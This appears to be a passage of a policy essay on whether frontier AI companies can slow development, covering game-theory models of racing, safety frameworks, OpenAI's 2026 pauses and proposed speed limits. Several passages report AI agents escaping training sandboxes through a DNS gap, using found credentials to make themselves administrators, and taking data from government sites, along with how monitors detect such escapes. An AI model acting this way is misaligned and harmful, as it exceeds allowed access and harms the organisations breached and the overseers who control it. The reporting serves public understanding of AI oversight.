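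Gan then compares how much a month's delay must lower the total hazard to be worthwhile under the common rule and in a race. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percentage points, which just makes up for receiving the money later. For racing companies, it is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ is the 7.5% advantage from a month's lead, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value, one half. With three companies, that comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing company refuses any month's delay that lowers the hazard by less than this, even though the industry as a whole would accept a reduction one thirty-third as large.

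| Arrangement in Gan's model | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
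| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that comes from the prize depends on which problem is removed first. Removing the prize first, as in the second row, closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each company count all the harm its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterward accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. Each problem makes the other worse, because a company that ignores two thirds of the damage will take bigger risks for the same prize.

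The results don't fully support either side of the argument about regulatory capture. Gan finds that extra competitors make each company race harder, which counts against the view of David Sacks and others that AI is safer when it is more widely distributed. But Gan also finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. That goes much further than releasing an open-weight model, since companies would also have to share the research behind it as they did it. Gan's analysis leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read that research.

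### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan tests the companies' claim by having one of the three slow to 0.06% while the other two do as they please. The two rivals cut their own research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. In this model, Anthropic was therefore right that one company achieves much less alone, but lowering the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would still be a major achievement for a single company.

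Gan's formula for a company's payoff also gives the loss from slowing down. It multiplies the company's chance of surviving, a discount for arriving late, and one plus three times its chance of winning the prize. The chance is multiplied by three because the prize is worth three times what each surviving company keeps anyway. When everyone races, a company's payoff is 0.25 × 0.96 × 2 = 0.48. The company that slows to 0.06% has a better chance of surviving but only about a 1% chance of the prize, so its payoff is 0.43 × 0.84 × 1.04 = 0.38. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to milder restraint.

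| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk, one company restrained | Catastrophe risk, same limit for all | Restrained company's payoff, if racing is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | about 99 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | about 97 |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | about 79 |

A company that cut its research share from 50% to 10% would lose almost no expected value, because the better odds of survival would make up for the worse odds of winning. Near-total restraint would reduce its expected value by about a fifth. Its restraint would roughly double its rivals' expected value.

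The temptation to break a common rule is much greater. If all three companies kept to 0.06%, each would have a payoff of about 1.6, more than three times what it gets from racing. If one of them then went back to 50% while the others stayed at 0.06%, it would get about 2.2. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and Gan concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary pledge.

Milder restraint may hurt a company more than Gan's model suggests. Gan set the strength of the contest so that a company would just prefer a share of 50%, and a small move away from the best choice never lowers the payoff much (although 10% is far from 50%). The payoff also leaves out everything a company earns during the takeoff, and the company's compute keeps doubling whatever its customers think of it. A real company that fell behind would sell less and could buy fewer chips. Rivals might also speed up in response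 to slight restraint, as they would if the prize were smaller than Gan assumes.

### Where the model breaks down

The model's inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, the group judged that a government limit on each company's risk would reduce the 75% to about 40%, and Gan uses that judgment to set how useful safety research is. Gan also assumed that companies race at the 50% research share, then solved for the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how powerful the prize would need to be if the other numbers were right, but it cannot show that the prize is what makes real companies race.

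If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, 50% is not a stable choice at any strength of competition. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. Nor is 50% stable if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%, and the medians in surveys of AI researchers are below 11.8%. These figures are not quite comparable with Gan's, which assumes that a full-speed takeoff is happening, but they suggest that many people who worry about AI would not think they live in the 75% world.

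These failures give little reason to expect companies to hold back. When the danger is low, companies race past 50% even without a prize, because they have less reason to wait. When the takeoff is short and competition stays at its original strength, they put all the compute they can into research. When the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but competition explains an average of 44% of the gap instead of 65%.

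A more serious weakness is that the model's case for slowing down depends on safety research working. If researchers learned nothing with the extra time, delay would only lengthen everyone's exposure to dangerous AI models, and in Gan's baseline a racing company would not slow down and a common rule would not require it to. Amodei asked the campaigners of 2023 what they would do with the time, and the same question applies to Gan's model. The model also doesn't let companies change their research share along the way. A real company could hurry through the safer early stages and slow down before the dangerous last few months, or wait to see what its rivals did.

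### How much room a leader has

Gan's three companies start level, but real companies do not, and one with a lead can use some of it to slow down. By the arrival formula, a company about four months ahead could halve its research share and still finish roughly level with its rivals. If a company that started level did the same, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 27%. A manager would hate to lose those six points, but saying the company "cannot" slow down is putting it strongly.

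In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers. The lead could be fleeting, according to the article, but the market was unlikely to be winner-take-all, which would make second place more bearable. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. Its operating margin was 15%, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges. A company in that position could afford several slower months, but it is much more doubtful that it could stay slow for years with $682 billion of bills to come.

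Companies have already slowed down alone for short periods, without a common rule or anyone's permission. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and by Mowshowitz's account it gained ground on Anthropic in the same quarter. Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model to improve its security. However, a two-week pause gives up very little, and both companies had a security problem that might have harmed them more if they had ignored it.

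Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a company takes a larger stand alone, although the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic could improve it. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic lost contracts to its rivals and, Nolan reports, warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away, but its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third.

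Critics think the argument from competition has become an excuse. Some of them complained in July that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, and The AI Daily Brief thought they had a point. The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that if a company promises to slow down only once it can confirm that all its main rivals are slowing down too, it can keep the promise without ever slowing down, because at least one rival will always refuse. The writer does not accuse Jack Clark of cynicism and admits to having no proof that Anthropic intends this.

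The objection is partly fair, but it would apply equally to a company in a real prisoner's dilemma, which would say exactly what Anthropic says and be telling the truth. A company's actions are more informative. If it sincerely wanted to slow down and only its rivals held it back, it would still take steps that did little harm to its position, such as giving up part of a lead or publishing how fast its research was accelerating. It would also name the conditions under which it would stop, in enough detail for outsiders to tell when its rivals had met them. Amodei's essay does less than this. He says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but does not say how much advantage Anthropic would give up without coordination.

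### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has long justified competing by describing what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic would show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and would get companies to compete on safety. If customers, recruits and regulators reward the safest company, its rivals have to copy it. In the two-by-two game, those rewards raise the payoff for a company that slows down. If they raised it enough, companies would slow down without an agreement.

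The strategy has had some success. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety measures that grow stricter as its models become more capable. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In September 2026, Amodei offered to let in outside evaluators, and Altman matched the offer within hours. Anthropic has also given strong support to the commercial half of the argument by making $17 billion in a quarter while telling investors that its technology might be an existential risk to humanity.

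Anthropic has since weakened the policy that OpenAI and Google copied. The original version included a promise to pause if Anthropic's safety measures could not keep up with its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical account of what followed, records that version 2.0 replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones in October 2024. SaferAI, an independent group that grades AI companies' risk management, responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. It sets safety goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and some outside review.

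Anthropic now says that some future safety measures may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). It may be right, but its change of position still undermines the race to the top, because a company that leads by example has to keep doing so when others do not follow. Customers did not punish Anthropic for the lower scores, and investors valued it far more highly after each one. Its main rivals also did not follow its example in the dispute with the Pentagon.

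Companies have mostly copied measures that do not slow them down. Publishing a framework or admitting evaluators takes some effort and causes some embarrassment, but it does not put the next model months behind. Gan's results suggest that if all three companies raised their safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. That is a substantial gain, slightly more than one company could achieve by nearly halting its capability research alone. But the companies would also offset some of it by racing faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September also covers safety controls but not speed.

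Amodei still uses the phrase "race to the top" and says his three-step plan would encourage one. But using outside evaluators is the only part of the plan that Anthropic has promised to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and Amodei wants governments to require those rivals to do the same.

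## Can rival companies hold back without being made to?

Gan concluded that three racing companies would not keep a voluntary pledge. But each company in that model picks its research share only once, so none can respond when a rival cheats. Real companies watch one another and can change course within weeks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can do this, and ask when profit alone would lead both to hold back, with no government involved.

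### A race with a shared danger

In their model, each company chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Its capability is the sum of all the development it has done, and the frontier is the capability of the leading company. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one, so a company at full speed gains capability faster than the threshold rises.

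There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits could happen at any time, and the risk generally grows as the gap widens. A pause does not remove this risk immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

A company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together.

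A company using the racing strategy always goes at full speed. A company using the pacing strategy races if it is behind, until it catches up. If it is ahead, it may race a little further before stopping to wait for its rival or for safety. Once the companies are level, both race if they are below the threshold, move at speed *g* if they are on it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

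This would be an odd truce, because companies that are behind could rush to catch up without breaking it, while the leader would have to let its lead disappear.

### When pacing pays better than racing

Suppose the companies are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) and no disaster happens. With a discount rate of *r*, their future profit is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) times their current profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them, with a chance of λ per unit of time. Their future profit is then worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) times their current profit. The true hazard changes as the gap between the companies widens, so for λ Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

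Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *r* − *g*(α − β) is no larger than *r* − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth that companies get from racing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, it equals 0.05. With time measured in years, profits would grow about 10% a year in a race and 5% a year at the safe pace, so the companies would prefer the safe pace only if racing carried at least about a 5% chance of disaster every year.

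Faster growth raises that bar a lot. If racing doubled both companies' profits each year, α − β would be 0.69 and the bar 0.35, which means a 29% chance of disaster per year. Anthropic's revenue recently grew twelvefold in a year. The comparison is rough, because the model assumes that growth continues forever and that companies discount the future even faster than their profits grow. But it suggests that a fast-growing company could accept a danger most people would find appalling. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits. If they cared at all about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

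### Why companies might race anyway

Below the bar, pacing cannot last, because either company could do better by switching to full speed, whatever its rival did. At or above the bar, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium, meaning neither company can gain by abandoning it while the other keeps to it. However, racing can also be an equilibrium for the same two companies.

A leader on the threshold may face a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth and gets nothing in return, because the rival doesn't slow down. Slowing is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this second bar is 0.15. With a hazard between 0.05 and 0.15, the companies could either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other, as in the assurance game. Above 0.15, racing by everyone is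 no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would choose to slow down for a while even against a rival that never did.

The two bars are (1 − *g*)β apart. The more a company suffers from its rival's progress, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on expectations.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company with a small lead considers slowing down, or "pacing". If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's future profit is worth 0.3396 times its current rate of profit. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races, though trying to pace would have lost it only 1.5%. By the same formulas, it would have got about 0.370 if the rival had paced too. A leader with these payoffs should therefore try pacing if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will reciprocate. The numbers are illustrative, so the 17% is not an estimate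 for OpenAI or Google, but the example shows that a company does not always need much trust to make a first move worthwhile.

If safety starts far behind the frontier, a leader following the pacing strategy will race forever, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up. So if capabilities have already outrun alignment research by a wide margin, companies that could have held back earlier might no longer find it worthwhile.

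Faster safety research helps by lowering the two bars, from 0.05 and 0.15 when *g* is 0.5 to 0.01 and 0.03 when *g* is 0.9. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

Companies can also deter cheating with a "grim trigger", under which both pace until one departs from the agreed path and then both race forever. The threat is credible when the hazard is below the second bar, because racing is then the best response to a racing rival. It is also alarming, because carrying it out would endanger everyone further. Under some conditions, two patient companies would prefer an unsafe arrangement in which they take turns developing models beyond the safety threshold, because both can earn more that way than by pacing.

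### What hidden models change

In the first version of the model, each company can see how far the other has got. In a second version, a new capability stays inside the company for a fixed time before its rival can observe it. A company that cheats can race throughout that delay while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat has a lead that it will keep until a disaster happens.

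The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's condition to the example above, assuming a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15% a year.

| Annual hazard from racing | Possible equilibria if progress is visible | Longest delay at which pacing still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing | None |
| 0.055 | Racing or pacing | About 6 months |
| 0.06 | Racing or pacing | About 12 months |
| 0.10 | Racing or pacing | Almost 6 years |
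| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Any length |

When the hazard is only slightly above the first threshold, a year of secrecy is enough to rule out pacing. If the companies hide their models and start out even, both may race, however great the hazard, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground while its rival pushed the frontier forward anyway.

Frontier companies keep strong models to themselves, including the prototype that led the July attack. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in an embedded evaluator. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in November on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such scores would help rivals trust one another only if companies published them promptly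 for unreleased models.

The July attack also shows a weakness in this part of the model, which assumes that a hidden AI system endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. If internal systems are dangerous from the day they exist, secret racing is worse for the public and riskier for the company that cheats than the model implies. That added risk might deter some companies.

A bigger simplification is that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is. In August 2026, OpenAI decided it had to stop some of its training, while Anthropic said it did not need to.

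### OpenAI's pause in the summer

OpenAI explained its decision on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out the safeguards the company promises at each level of capability.

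Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more restricted form. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post, because it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended. Many other tasks involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

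OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate risky work from the internet and the rest of its network. It also built a new monitoring system, in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much compute as the work it covers, and it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Over a year or more, the monitoring could easily cost OpenAI more than the pause did.

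No rival stopped alongside OpenAI. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehavior that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Nobody has reported whether this was the run it had held back.

On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The next day, he said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside and suggested that a joint plan might be coming, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.

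By then OpenAI had launched Astra, and demand was so heavy that, to save compute, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that short of compute gives up less by pausing research than it seems to, because it can use at least some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage gives outsiders reason not to assume that every delay is a sacrifice.

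### The pause of September 20 to October 1

On September 20, OpenAI had a smaller accident. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot on the live internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

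OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for other weaknesses. ChatGPT and the company's paid services continued as usual. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1. By then the affected run had been stopped for eleven days, and the other work perhaps for less.

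News coverage made the cause seem more dramatic. The headline of Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the pause to incidents that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. In another, they took information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere. The information was public in both cases. In its own report, OpenAI gave the escape to the chatbot as the reason for the pause.

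OpenAI blocked the gap at two separate layers and said it would never restart the affected run. The agent had escaped even though training penalized this kind of escape, so OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment work. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI said it was still working toward that standard.

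In November, OpenAI published a fuller set of rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains frontier models without an internet connection, stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

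Anthropic may have slowed some work around this time as well. 北京商报 reports that in July and August the company reviewed more than 141,000 hacking evaluations and disclosed three escapes, all from an outside partner's badly configured test systems. Two companies did not know that Claude models had got into their systems until Anthropic told them. The newspaper adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and paused nonessential training, but it gives no source for this. If the report is right, Anthropic did part of what it had said in August was unnecessary.

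### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a pause that did not depend on what its competitors did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recalls that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

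From October 2024, an exception to the promise, set out in a footnote, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic dropped the main promise 16 months after this exception took effect.

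When version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and so does version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

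Asking the leader to wait makes some sense, because a company that is behind cannot lower the frontier by stopping. The leader also waits in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, but in their basic model everyone can see who is ahead. Anthropic's leaders have to judge who is ahead while their rivals keep strong models hidden, and any company that would rather not stop can find reasons to doubt its lead.

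In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) said that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and relying instead on its own judgment of whether a model's benefits exceeded its risks, but he credited the company with admitting this openly before it broke a commitment. He has a point, since a promise that would have collapsed under pressure gave rivals false assurance. But if the companies are in an assurance game, the announcement also gave OpenAI and Google less reason to hold back.

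### Promises at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Fortune noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pause development at the "Critical" level. But the April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

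In August 2026, when a model first appeared to have reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had a reasonable case for the rewrite, since it had written most of the framework in 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. It also held back a lot of work on Astra. But some training continued once it met the new security requirements, and the public learned that the rules were changing at the same time as it learned of the event that should have tested them.

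Google DeepMind's promises have been looser. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, but it also allowed the company to take other precautions instead. The February 2025 version described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

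These promises are voluntary, and the companies that made them can change them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that may go beyond what the law requires. California's SB 53 gives published frameworks some legal force, but a company can still publish a weaker one.

Exceptions that let a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival could in principle support restraint, since the grim trigger works only because each company is ready to race if the other does. But both companies must know which act counts as a breach, and these frameworks have different thresholds, which each company interprets for itself. If one company relaxed its safeguards because of a rival's release, a third could cite that decision as a reason to relax its own, and each could claim to have kept its commitments.

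### Restraint or repair?

Most of what OpenAI did in 2026 looks like an effort to fix what had already gone wrong. Both pauses followed accidents, and the September pause ended when the company was satisfied with its fix, regardless of what its rivals were doing. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop, beginning with the warning signs in May, and did not pause until its agents had broken into another company. In one test before the break-in, a model from the same family as Astra found security credentials left by earlier agents and used them to make itself an administrator, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

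A company has selfish reasons to fix a leaking sandbox, since another attack like July's could bring lawsuits and frighten customers. OpenAI could also do a lot about its own sandbox without anyone's cooperation. The companies that Fudenberg and Koh describe face a danger that one company cannot remove by slowing down while an equally matched rival races on. OpenAI's repairs are therefore weak evidence that it would hold back from building a stronger model that its rivals were also about to build.

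Some of OpenAI's decisions went beyond repairs. In August, it kept its largest run on hold to gather evidence about alignment, which no security patch could provide. The September escape caused no reported harm, yet OpenAI stopped training and evaluating all its strongest models. It also took on the cost of monitoring without waiting for others to do the same. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, and OpenAI had gained ground on Anthropic during the third quarter, so it is hard to tell how large the cost was.

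A company would give better evidence of restraint if it stopped at a limit it had announced in advance, before anything went wrong, and if, even after fixing its own systems, it stayed there because alignment research had not caught up. OpenAI's pause in its largest training run comes closest, but how long it lasted is not public.

Altman and Brockman have since proposed something like Fudenberg and Koh's pacing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, they call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would loosen the limits as safety methods improved, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises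 to work with other frontier companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

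## What would a pacing rule limit, and who would check it?

The July signers did not define their "technical and governance tools," just as Altman and Brockman did not define their shared limits. A rule that slows AI development has to limit something people can measure, and someone outside the company has to see the measurement. The technical tools would therefore include meters for chip use, tests of what models can do, and logs of what AI agents do inside a company. The governance tools would include an agency to set the limit, qualified inspectors, and penalties for companies that exceed the limit.

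Thezvi reprinted a reaction to the statement from an online commenter named Nick, who had "no idea" how anyone would measure the speed limit. A government could limit the compute used to train a model, the share of a company's compute used for research, the time between generations of models, the amount of research that AI does, or the risk assessors think a model poses. Compute is much easier to measure than risk, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

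### Limits on compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model, and an inspector can estimate it by counting chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶, the figure in California's SB 53, in about 29 days. A data center of that size is hard to hide, and the inspector can also check the estimate against its electricity use.

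Existing compute thresholds determine which companies have duties, but they don't limit how much compute those companies may use. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. A pacing rule would make a threshold like this a limit that developers could not exceed.

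A company could appear to stay under the ceiling by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones and reporting each separately. It could also train a model up to the limit and then let it reason for longer about each problem, which uses compute only after training. Even an honest company could train more capable models under the same ceiling as its algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model trained at the ceiling in three years would match one trained today with eight times as much compute. The regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling. This would hurt the company with the most chips the most, because it would lose an advantage it had paid for, though it could still use those chips to serve customers.

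A limit on the share of compute that goes to research, like Gan's common rule, is closer to what the July signers worry about. A company's own records show which jobs ran on which chips, but the company decides what to call each job. Training that makes Claude better at refusing to help hackers may also make it better at following instructions in general, so Anthropic could call it safety work or capability work. A fixed share also lets research compute grow with the company's total compute. If the total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 10% of it quadruples in a year. In Gan's model, halving the share delayed companies by only about four months, so the limit would need to be very strict to matter, and that would also delay whatever good the next models could do.

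### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's November essay instead proposes a waiting period, set by law, before a company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs that companies have used AI for years to do, such as writing code to filter data. At the other is what he calls "full RSI", in which models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of full RSI and that no company should do it.

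Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days, and only if Anthropic made no progress during them. By the same arithmetic, the law that Amodei wants, with waits of 60 to 90 days, would add 360 to 540 days, at the lower end of the "extra year or two" that he says would greatly reduce the risk. Häggström's deeper objection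 is that Amodei won't impose the longer wait on Anthropic unless its rivals have to accept it too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally.

How much a wait slows a company depends on how fast the company would otherwise go. The table shows the speed of progress with a wait as a percentage of the speed without one, assuming work on the next model stops completely during the wait.

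| Time to build one generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

A 14-day wait would barely slow a company that needs half a year for each generation. If models became able to build their successors in a month, a 90-day wait would cut the company's speed to a quarter. With that wait, it could complete at most about four generations a year, however fast its models worked. The proposal would therefore slow the runaway process that the July signers described much more than it would slow ordinary progress. In practice both effects would be smaller, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait.

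A company could also follow the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. It could produce a series of models, none "significantly" better than the last, or use unfinished versions of a model for research before its training officially ended. Anthropic's own wait also exempts safety and security work, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The exemption makes sense because the wait is meant to allow time for safety research, but a tool built to find flaws in training can also make training faster. The wait is less of a burden than it might seem, because the company can still sell the new model in the meantime.

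Anthropic made a larger sacrifice at the same time by postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. If so, it is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's two pauses, which both followed accidents. Parekh reports Amodei saying that six weeks is a lot when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of the dozens already moved. The measures are voluntary and Amodei calls them experiments, so Anthropic remains free to end them.

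### Limiting how much of the research AI does

A government could instead limit automated research directly. Counting the code that AI writes would be easy, but it would overstate progress, as Anthropic admits about its own figures. A measure of how much faster the models are improving would be more useful, and METR tried to produce one in the autumn of 2026.

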